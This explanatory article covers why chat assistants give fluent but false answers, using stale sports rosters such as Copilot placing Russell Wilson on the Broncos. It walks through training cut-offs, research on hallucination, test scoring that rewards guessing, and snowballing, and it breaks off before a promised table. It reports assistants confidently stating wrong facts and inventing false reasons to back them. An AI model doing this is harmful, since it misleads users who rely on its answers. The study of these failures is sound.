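# Fluent but ungrounded answers: using checkable facts such as rosters to detect confident errors in chat assistants

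## What is the difference between a fluent answer and a grounded one?

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot or Google's Gemini, answers questions in ordinary prose using a language model, a program that generates text one small piece at a time. The prose is usually well written, but it can contain a plausible statement that is false or that no source supports, which researchers call a hallucination. Many hallucinations are hard to confirm because they concern matters on which informed people might disagree. But if an assistant wrongly names someone as a player on a sports team, readers can check the name against the roster, the team's published list of players.

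In January 2026, when eight teams remained in the playoffs of the National Football League (NFL), the top American football league, USA Today journalists asked Copilot to predict the winner and score of each remaining game. They then asked it for the most valuable player (MVP) of the Super Bowl, the league's final. According to USA Today's *NFL playoff predictions by Microsoft Copilot AI for every game*, Copilot predicted that the Denver Broncos would beat the Seattle Seahawks 23–19. It picked Denver's quarterback, Bo Nix, as MVP, partly for his "steady poise under pressure". But it named Nix only after being reminded that another quarterback, Russell Wilson, was no longer on the Broncos. The newspaper did not print the earlier answer, so exactly what it contained about Wilson is unknown.

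Wilson had left Denver 22 months earlier. In March 2024, the league's website reported in *Broncos inform quarterback Russell Wilson he will be released* that the club was releasing him after two seasons. He had since played for Pittsburgh and then the New York Giants. USA Today's own article included a photograph from the first week of the season with a caption identifying him as the Giants' quarterback. Other parts of Copilot's output were up to date, since one of its reasons for backing the New England Patriots was their 16–3 win in the round that had just finished.

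At the start of the 2025 season, Charles Woodson, a Hall of Fame defensive back who is now an analyst for Fox, asked ChatGPT how many games the Green Bay Packers had won inside their division the year before. ChatGPT answered that they had gone 0–6, with no wins. Woodson repeated this on national television, and a viewer soon corrected him online. Green Bay had beaten Chicago, so the record was 1–5. Woodson described his mistake on air on 4 January 2026, and Awful Announcing, a website about sports media, published his account. The wrong figure would have given him no reason for suspicion. Green Bay won 11 games and lost 6 that season, so six division losses would have matched the total exactly.

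Neither account records which model was running or whether the assistant searched the web first, so the cause of each error is unknown. More is known about the stages at which such errors can arise.

### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, but a rare name may take several. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Microsoft's (2026) *Transparency Note for Microsoft Copilot (for individuals)* describes large language models as learning from large amounts of text "to predict words in sequences", and OpenAI's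 *Responsible and safe use of AI* describes the models behind ChatGPT in much the same way.

Suppose a model is continuing the text "The Broncos' quarterback is" and gives "Nix" a probability of 0.7, "Wilson" 0.2, and other names the rest. (The numbers are invented, and each surname counts as one token.) If the model samples from these probabilities, it will write "Wilson" about one time in five. The sentence is equally grammatical with either name, and the rest of the answer builds on the chosen name because every later token depends on it. If asked the same question again, the model may answer "Nix".

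Those probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. What a model can recall from the weights alone is its parametric knowledge. The weights contain no table of rosters that an engineer could open and correct. They make some continuations more likely than others, and the text of 2022 and 2023 strongly associates Wilson with the Broncos. Denver gave up five draft picks and three players for him, then signed him to a contract worth $242.6 million, and sportswriters covered both at length. Even the report of his release mentions him and the Broncos together throughout.

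Training also stops at some date, and the model's weights hold little or no information about events after this cut-off. In a post on Copilot's web search, Microsoft calls such gaps inevitable in every large language model. Anthropic warns Claude users about the same weakness on current events in *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*. A cut-off before March 2024 would be enough to explain why a model places Wilson in Denver. A model with a later cut-off could still make this error, because the old text stays in the training data alongside the new.

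Many assistants can use information from after the cut-off through retrieval, which means fetching pages or records and adding them to the model's input before it answers. The model still predicts tokens, but its input now includes, say, this week's roster. Microsoft says the consumer version of Copilot first filters a request for harmful content, then determines whether it needs web data and which model should handle it. If the request needs web data, the model works from search results, the user's prompt, the recent conversation and the company's standing instructions, and the reply links to the pages. According to a Microsoft support page, the workplace version of Copilot writes a short query based on the prompt and sends it to Bing.

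Retrieval is therefore optional, and the user usually doesn't see the choice being made. If the system runs no search and the user supplies no document, the answer is closed-book and rests on parametric knowledge plus whatever the user has typed. What the user types can matter a good deal. As USA Today describes it, the journalists' reminder concerned only Wilson, and Copilot then produced Nix's name. If that account is accurate, the right name was already available to Copilot, in its weights or in search results, before anyone corrected it.

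Awful Announcing explained the Woodson error by saying that ChatGPT predicts likely words and "can't fact-check itself". That is close to the truth for a closed-book answer, but too strong for an assistant with web search, which can fetch the league standings and answer from them, though it may not do so for a question that looks easy.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes recent gains in capability to this use of extra computing power, but finds that leading systems still fail at some simple tasks, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. The model produces the intermediate steps by predicting tokens, just as it produces the final answer. In these steps, it can recall that Wilson changed teams or call for a search, but it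 can also start with the wrong quarterback and make no further mistakes. The press release for the same report, published by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, describes hallucinations as having become less common, which does not mean they are rare.

### Fluency, factuality and grounding

Fluency is how well an answer reads, including its grammar, coherence, order and assured tone. Models learn it almost directly from next-token prediction, because so much of their training text consists of well-formed sentences. Copilot's phrase about steady poise would read just as smoothly if it described any other quarterback in the league. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns users that ChatGPT may sound confident when it is wrong, and gives incorrect dates and invented quotations as examples.

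Factuality is whether the statements in an answer are true at the date in question. The definition includes the date because the same statement can be true at one time and false at another. For example, "Russell Wilson is on the Broncos' roster" was true in December 2023 but false in January 2026.

A forecast is neither true nor false when it is made, and this applies to Copilot's choice of Nix as MVP, which USA Today published. Nix injured his ankle within days, and *NFL playoff picks*, the league website's preview of the next round, had Denver relying on Jarrett Stidham, a substitute who had not thrown a pass in a real game for two years. The injury badly hurt the prediction's chances but did not make it a hallucination, because a forecaster can have every fact right in January and still be wrong about February. Treating Wilson as a current Denver player, by contrast, was already a mistake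 on the day it was done.

An answer is grounded if an identifiable source, such as a retrieved page or a supplied document, supports its statements. Companies use the word a little differently. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* uses "grounding" for something the system does, which is to connect a response to real information such as files or web pages. A fact-checker needs to know whether the source for a given sentence supports that sentence. An assistant can run a search, attach links and still make statements that the linked pages don't support. Microsoft's transparency note says that responses drawn from high-authority web pages might misrepresent them.

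In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They scored sourcing and accuracy separately. Gizmodo's *AI assistants get news wrong 45% of the time, study finds* reports that 31% of the responses had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions.

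Truth and support can come apart in either direction. The examples below are constructed, and each is judged as of early January 2026.

| | An identifiable source supports it | No source supports it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Bo Nix is on the Broncos' roster", with a link to the club's current roster page | "Bo Nix is on the Broncos' roster", recalled from the weights, with no link |
| False | "Russell Wilson is on the Broncos' roster", copied faithfully from a page dated October 2023 | "Russell Wilson is on the Broncos' roster", recalled from the weights, with no link |

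A reader who does not already follow the Broncos cannot tell the two unsupported statements apart without looking the matter up, and the true one is no easier to check than the false one. Woodson was in roughly this position. His question had a definite answer, but he has not mentioned any source for the reply he received.

People tend to overlook false statements that come with a source. During the EBU study, someone asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu. According to Gizmodo, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A recent source can also be unsuitable. According to The Jakarta Post's *AI not a reliable source of news, EU media study says* (2025), Gemini answered Radio France's question about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute by repeating a crude joke as fact, apparently from a comedian's satirical column.

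A page from October 2023 seems to support only a claim about October 2023, so the copied statement about Wilson has no real support. Including the date would fix the error, since "Wilson was on the roster in October 2023" is both true and supported. Microsoft similarly warns users that an old website can lead Copilot to an outdated answer, and suggests asking Copilot to confirm the publication date and show the exact section.

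### Why a roster makes a good test fact

A roster is public, so anyone can check it. A player is either on it or not, whereas people can disagree about whether Denver's defense is "consistent". The club or the league decides who belongs, so its record is authoritative.

Rosters also change often enough to expose stale information. The correct answer to "Which team does Russell Wilson play for?" was Seattle in 2021, Denver in 2022 and 2023, Pittsburgh in 2024 and the Giants in 2025. He retired in 2026, and the correct answer became "none". A wrong answer can suggest how old the information behind it is. Denver, for example, was correct from his trade there in 2022 until his release in 2024.

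A test question has to be as exact as the record it is checked against, so it should name both the list and the day. The list matters because a player can be on the roster without playing. Late in the 2023 season, Denver benched Wilson in favour of Stidham, but Wilson stayed on the team for more than two months. The day matters because a team can announce a player's release before it takes effect. On a Monday in early March 2024, the Broncos told Wilson they would release him once the new league year began on 13 March, so for several days the news of his departure was accurate while he was still under contract.

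Many institutions outside sport keep similar lists. Governments publish their cabinet members, listed companies disclose their directors, and courts name their judges. These lists raise the same small difficulties as rosters. A minister may be serving in an acting capacity, a director's resignation may take effect weeks after the company announces it, and a judge may be confirmed some time before taking the oath.

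Assistants have made such mistakes even about some of the best-known offices. In the German part of the EBU study, journalists at the broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) found factual problems in 29% of the responses. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* cites an answer that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office, and one that named Jens Stoltenberg as secretary general of NATO after Mark Rutte had succeeded him. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as pope after he had died and Leo XIV had taken office. Those answers came from the assistants of 2025, which newer models have since replaced. The Copilot error about Wilson came some months later and concerned a far older change, so the recency of events cannot be the only cause of these errors.

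## Why do assistants state wrong facts instead of saying that they do not know?

When a model gives a wrong name in a closed-book answer, it has failed both to produce the right name and to say "I don't know". It may not produce the right name because the fact changed after the training cut-off or was too rare in the training data for the model to learn. Sometimes the weights hold the fact, but the model does not retrieve it for that question. In all these cases the assistant could still decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. One prominent explanation for why models guess instead is that developers test them in ways that give no credit for declining to answer.

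### Facts that changed after the training cut-off

Developers publish cut-off dates for their models. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four of the company's current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026. Dates for older Claude models appear in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

| Model | Date the maker gives |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 |
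| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | January 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | August 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 |

None of these models could have learned from training about any games in the NFL season that began in September 2026, or about players who changed clubs during it. Claude Opus 3's training data ended while Russell Wilson was still Denver's quarterback, so it could not have learned of his release from training.

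A model's information also ages while the model is in use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with training data up to June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page says the model will not be retired before September 2027, when its newest training data will be 14 months old.

A model's knowledge can also become unreliable before its training cut-off. Anthropic publishes two dates for some models, one for training data and an earlier or equal one for "reliable knowledge". For Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. For Haiku 4.5, the training data runs to July 2025, but the comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page shows February 2025. A likely reason for such gaps is that people keep writing about an event for months or years, so a model trained in the summer has seen only the first reports of that spring's events.

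It is hard to get a model to abstain on outdated facts because nothing in its weights marks them as outdated. A model trained only on text from 2023 will give Denver a very high probability as Russell Wilson's team, which is correct as a prediction of that text. Any method that makes a model abstain when its probabilities are low will therefore fail to prevent this outdated answer.

If the training data includes both the old club and the new one, the two compete. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucination as the result of such competition, in which a wrong association can outweigh the right one. The study examined Olmo-7B, an open model whose training text is public, so the researchers could trace associations back to that text. In one example, the model had to complete a name beginning with "El", belonging to a successful singer born in New York.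 Elvis Crespo fit the description, but the model tended towards singers born elsewhere. Adding the sentence that the singer never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely. The sentence gave no reason to choose him, but he wrote songs for the film, so it contained words that often occur near his name.

Sun and colleagues measure the association between an input piece s and an output piece o as Ψ = log [P(o | s) / P(o)], which compares how often o appears when s is in the input with how often it appears overall. As an invented example, suppose that a model names Denver in 1% of all its answers about football and the Giants in 1%, but that when the question mentions Wilson, it names Denver in 40% and the Giants in 10%. With natural logarithms, Ψ is about 3.7 for Denver and 2.3 for the Giants, so the model is more likely to answer Denver, although both teams appear in its training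 text. They list outdated training text among the sources of such wrong associations. They offer this analysis as an intuitive account, and their formula for adding up the associations assumes that they are independent, which words in a sentence rarely are.

### Facts that were rare in the training data

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, uses this example to introduce a mathematical argument that such errors follow from ordinary training, even if every sentence in the training data is true. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

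The argument starts with pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. The plausible texts that a model might write fall into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. The next step is a sorting task, in which each example must be labeled as valid or not. Half of the examples are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors, drawn from E with equal probability.

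Any language model can do this sorting. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Let c be the share of examples that this rule labels wrongly, and g the probability that the model writes an error when it generates text. Kalai and colleagues prove that

g ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ.

A model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, minus two corrections that are usually small. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the probability that those texts have in the training distribution, which is one kind of miscalibration. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the gap were large, scaling those probabilities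 up or down together would improve the model's predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements.

The proof considers the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. The first is accepting an error as valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting task, but the rule accepts only texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, so the error's share of the model's output is at least twice as large. The second is rejecting a valid text. If the rejected valid texts make up 10% of the training distribution, they make up 5% of the sorting task. Because δ is small, the model must also put about 10% of its probability on texts below the threshold. Each valid text there gets at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for little of this 10% and errors account for most of it. The writing errors are therefore again about twice the sorting errors.

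For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If a model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements and δ is 0.02, it will state a wrong birthday at least 17% of the time. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones almost perfectly and rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can tell whether a person's birthday is correct only if it has seen that birthday in training.

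Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model has not seen by using an idea from Alan Turing for estimating what a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 200 of them are each the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many facts of that kind never appear. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

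In full, the bound says that with N training examples and a share s of facts seen once, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ. For birthdays, with s = 0.20 and 100 million examples, this comes to about 18% before subtracting δ. With one million examples, it falls to about 8%. Some training method gets close to this error rate while staying calibrated, so the bound is reasonably tight.

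The theorem applies less well to club membership than to birthdays. The NFL has 32 clubs, so a question about a player's club has 31 wrong answers, and the term 2/|E| rises from 0.005 to 0.065. With the other numbers unchanged, the guaranteed error rate falls to about 12%. The theorem also assumes that each answer is an independent, evenly random choice, which is only roughly true of club membership. The general point still holds for the less famous players on a roster. If a reserve lineman's signing appeared in one list of transactions, his club is close to a fact seen once, and a model has little information from which to answer.

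Rarity cannot explain why an assistant places Wilson in Denver, because his move there was widely reported. Kalai and colleagues' framework does not naturally account for this error, because it classifies each text as valid or invalid regardless of the date.

Models can also get frequently repeated facts wrong for other reasons. The *Nature* version notes that models have often invented references, even though the titles of books and articles appear in many places, such as publishers' pages and reference lists. It attributes this to how a neural network stores titles, which is less reliable than a database. Counting letters is another example. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and found one.

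### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Researchers at Google and the Technion tried to distinguish the facts a model has stored from those it can recall (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*). They built a test with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They ran 13 models with and without "thinking" (intermediate steps written before the answer) and collected eight responses to each question each time, about 4.5 million in all.

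To test whether a model had stored a fact, which they call encoding, they gave it the Wikipedia text up to the answer and asked it to continue the text or to answer a question about the next words. A fact counted as encoded if the model got either task right more than half the time. It counted as known if the model, without the article, answered each of four ordinary questions correctly more than half the time. Two of these questions asked for the fact in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. For example, one direction asks where Oasis played their first gig, and the other asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

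GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and 11–12% even with thinking. Increasing model size improved encoding more than recall. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% for the smallest to 23% for the largest, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

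The gap between encoding and recall was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the popular group but only 63.3% in the obscure group. Reverse questions were also harder: GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. This difference disappeared when the questions were multiple choice, so the model had encoded the link between the two names in both directions. An assistant may therefore be better at naming a player's club than at naming the club's players, and listing a whole roster adds other difficulties.

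Thinking let reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with no more than about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Since each fact needed only one step, Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model find what it has stored.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes one of two easy tasks, but it must answer all four harder questions to count as knowing it. Calderon and colleagues chose these thresholds because a single success is enough to prove storage, while reliable knowledge should hold up when the question is reworded. Still, they count a model that answers three of the four questions correctly as failing to recall the fact, even though a user who asked one of those three would have received the right answer. The comparisons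 between popular and obscure facts are less open to this criticism because the same definitions apply to both.

The two studies mean different things by "rare", which is partly why the results also seem to conflict with the claim that models cannot learn rare facts. Many websites copy even a little-visited Wikipedia page, and developers are likely to include it in training, perhaps several times. A birthday that appears only in a single obituary is much rarer. In addition, Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to models straight after pretraining, which few people use.

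The 95–98% figure cannot hold for facts newer than a model's cut-off. Calderon and colleagues selected only facts that do not change with time, and a roster changes every week of the season. If a club signed a player in October 2026, a model whose data ends in June has no stored record of it, so thinking cannot help the model recall it. The model might work out from other facts that its information is likely to be old, since players often change clubs in the spring. That would be a reason to abstain or search, but it wouldn't supply the new club's name. The study also doesn't cover facts that changed before the cut-off, where the weights hold two answers and thinking could produce the wrong one.

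### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

In the 2025 conference paper *Do I Know This Entity?*, Javier Ferrando and colleagues searched small open models from Google's Gemma 2 family for internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate components called features, and tested the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. Some features were active when the model could correctly state facts about the named thing, and others were active when it couldn't. When the researchers artificially strengthened an "unknown" feature, the chat model refused to answer more often. Strengthening a "known" feature made it refuse less often and invent details about names it had no information on.

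In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features associated with "can't answer" were active by default when a user asked a question. A familiar name activated "known answer" features, which inhibited the refusal. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but said that it couldn't tell when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model said that he played chess.

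The same thing can happen without anyone interfering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he had not written. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model couldn't recall the particular fact. An assistant could likewise give the wrong current team for a star such as Russell Wilson, yet decline to answer about a reserve player. Wilson's name is extremely familiar whether or not the model has learned his latest team.

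In these experiments, changing the features changed the answers, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the experiments used small or older models, and Anthropic's account is based on close study of a limited number of prompts. Neither team tested whether a familiar name leads to outdated answers in particular, so applying these findings to Wilson is an inference.

### Tests that reward guessing

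After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions, avoid harm and give correct answers. This stage, called post-training, partly teaches models to abstain when they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

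"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used tests and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. An "I don't know" might get three or four points, while a fair answer with some factual errors could get five or six. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which models to release, so a model that guesses has an advantage in each of these decisions.

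The proposed remedy is to charge for errors and to state the price in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version prints the penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3.) In an invented example, a model gives "Nix" a probability of 0.7 as Denver's quarterback, and this is also the true chance that the name is right.

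| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering "Nix" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | Abstain |

The choice of the threshold t depends on how harmful a mistake would be. For a pub quiz, a low threshold makes sense. A broadcaster about to name a player on air might want 0.9, but the assistant would then sometimes withhold a correct name.

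Two OpenAI models rank differently depending on whether errors are penalized. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If each correct answer adds one point and each error subtracts one, o4-mini scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. If each error subtracts three points, they score about −210 and −46. Declining every question would score 0, which is higher than either model's score under both penalties.

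When the prompt included a sentence instructing the models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Without that sentence, GPT-5-mini had evidently withheld many guesses, most of them wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the scoring rule would affect a developer's decision to adopt a fix for hallucination. With the fix, a model generates two answers, judges whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. They applied it to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject the fix. With a one-point penalty for each error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated the scoring rule,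 the fix improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At a penalty of zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

The experiment shows which kind of scoring would favour a fix, but not that scoring caused the models to guess. Testing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing how often they abstain.

### Objections and replies

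Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, although many writers have concluded that it is and the bound can seem to prove it. A system that used a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. By their own theorem, such a system must have a large δ, so it would match the distribution of ordinary text poorly. The bound therefore restricts models that imitate text closely, and post-training can move a model away from imitation. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states more briefly that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

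Kalai and colleagues accept that web search reduces hallucinations, but argue that it won't eliminate them. Some questions have no findable answer, and a test that gives no points for "I don't know" still rewards a guess when the search fails. This argument is sound, but a roster is nearly always on a public page. For roster questions, whether the assistant searches and reads the right page therefore probably matters more than how a test scores its guesses.

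Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that penalties for wrong answers are not new, citing work from 1970 and school examinations that deduct marks. They present two suggestions as new: telling the model the penalty in advance, and changing the main tests instead of adding special hallucination tests that developers can ignore. They also concede that real users rarely state how confident an answer should be, so a model that abstains well when the prompt includes a confidence threshold may not do so in an ordinary conversation. Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out useful replies in between, such as "he was with Denver in 2023, but check whether he has moved".

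GPT-5-mini complicates the claim that hallucination persists because of how tests are scored. OpenAI released the model even though it declined 63% of SimpleQA questions and most popular tests at the time gave no credit for declining. Developers can evidently accept a lower accuracy score when they want to. The scoring incentive may still slow them down, but it doesn't force them to release models that guess.

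Penalties also work only if a model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. When Kalai and colleagues told the four frontier models that they would lose three or nine points for an error, all four still gave enough wrong answers to make their average scores negative. Outdated facts make confidence even less reliable. A model that gives "Denver" a probability of 0.95 as Wilson's team will answer even when told to do so only above 0.9, and it will be wrong every time because the probability reflects old text.

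Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, objects in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT* that estimating uncertainty takes much more computation than guessing, and that the business incentives behind consumer products work against reducing hallucinations. The fix in the *Nature* experiment supports the point about computation, since it needs two answers and a comparison where an ordinary reply needs one answer. Kalai and colleagues' proposal would change what developers gain from a test score, but not what they pay for computation or how many users would leave an assistant that often said it didn't know.

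## How does one wrong fact lead to a polished but unsound conclusion?

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A reader can check validity by following the steps on the page, but has to look outside the text to check the premises.

Suppose that in January 2026 a fan asks an assistant how the Denver Broncos should play on offense in their next game. A shortened answer, constructed for illustration, might run as follows:

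1. Russell Wilson is Denver's quarterback.
2. Wilson's best throws are long, high passes.
3. A team should build its passing game on its quarterback's best throws.
4. Denver should therefore throw long more often.
5. Long passes take time to develop, so Denver's blockers will have to protect Wilson for longer.
6. Denver should therefore keep an extra player back to block and send out one receiver fewer.

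Lines 1 to 3 are premises, and line 4 follows from them. Lines 5 and 6 also follow, given a few ordinary assumptions about football. The plan is specific and consistent, and a coach could carry it out. But Wilson had left Denver 22 months earlier, so the plan is for a roster Denver no longer had. A reader who compares each line with the ones before it will find nothing wrong, because the false statement is in line 1 and there is no earlier line to compare it with.

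An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Bo Nix, Denver's actual quarterback, might also be at his best on long passes, in which case line 4 would be good advice by luck. The false premise leaves the conclusion unsupported but doesn't show that it is wrong. It also wouldn't affect parts of the answer that don't depend on it, such as a paragraph on the opposing defense's weaknesses.

### Why later text agrees with earlier text

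Once a model has written "Wilson", it computes every later token from input that includes that name. In an invented example, a model completing "Denver should rely on … passes" might give "long" a probability of 0.3 if the text so far names no quarterback, 0.6 if it names Wilson and 0.2 if it names Nix. The false premise raises the probability of whatever usually accompanies it in the training text. Articles that open by naming a team's quarterback rarely mention later that he left two years ago, so a model trained to continue such articles will give that correction a low probability, even if its weights hold the correct fact.

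Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, named this effect hallucination snowballing. They gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and another whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 flights between cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another. They chose questions they expected a model could not work out in the computation for a single token. ChatGPT began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 98.4% of the time and GPT-4 95.7%, so the models usually gave their answer before any visible reasoning. ChatGPT got 39.9% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 16.6%.

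When ChatGPT and GPT-4 began an answer with the wrong word, they went on to give false reasons for it. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. Asked about a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, it named John P. Hale. When asked about each supporting claim alone in a new session, GPT-4 answered that 13 was not a factor of 9677 and that Hale had gone to Bowdoin College. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Many of these errors therefore came from the earlier text in the answer and not from missing knowledge.

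The check favors models that tend to answer "no", because that was the correct response to a false claim. This tendency could have inflated the result for prime numbers, where the models' original mistake was also a "no". It cannot explain the results for senators and flights, where the same models had first wrongly answered "yes".

Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced their errors, to none on the senators, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. In one case, ChatGPT counted three flights out of a city that had only two, then based its route on the nonexistent flight. The models date from 2023 and the questions were chosen to be hard for them, so these error rates are a poor guide to those of current assistants.

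However, an early error does not make everything after it wrong. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people, then introduced errors into the first sentence of each and let the model continue. In one, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. These errors cut the share of correct facts in the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. In the second sentence the share hardly changed, from 92.0% to 91.5%, and over the whole remainder it was slightly higher than in the unaltered biographies.

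This probably differs from Zhang and colleagues' results because more depends on the false statement here. Little else in a biography of Ford depends on his exact date of birth, whereas lines 4 to 6 of the Denver plan all depend on who the quarterback is. An assistant that has just recommended long passes may also invent support for the advice, such as an account of how well Wilson threw last week.

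### When the user supplies the false fact

The wrong premise can also come from the question. A fan who asks how Denver should use Russell Wilson in the playoffs implies that he plays for Denver. Linguists call such a built-in assumption a presupposition.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether reasoning models challenge false presuppositions more often than models that answer directly. They collected about 13,000 claims that people had already checked: 10,418 based on Wikipedia, 1,945 about health and 693 from science. They asked six models five questions about each claim, ranging from a neutral request to a demand for a report confirming it. Each model answered with reasoning on and with it off or set to a minimum. Another language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed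 neutral. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators well, with an F1 score of 0.93 (a combined measure of missed and mistaken labels).

The table shows how often two of the models, with reasoning on, rejected false claims. The sample questions were written to fit the five levels and did not appear in the study.

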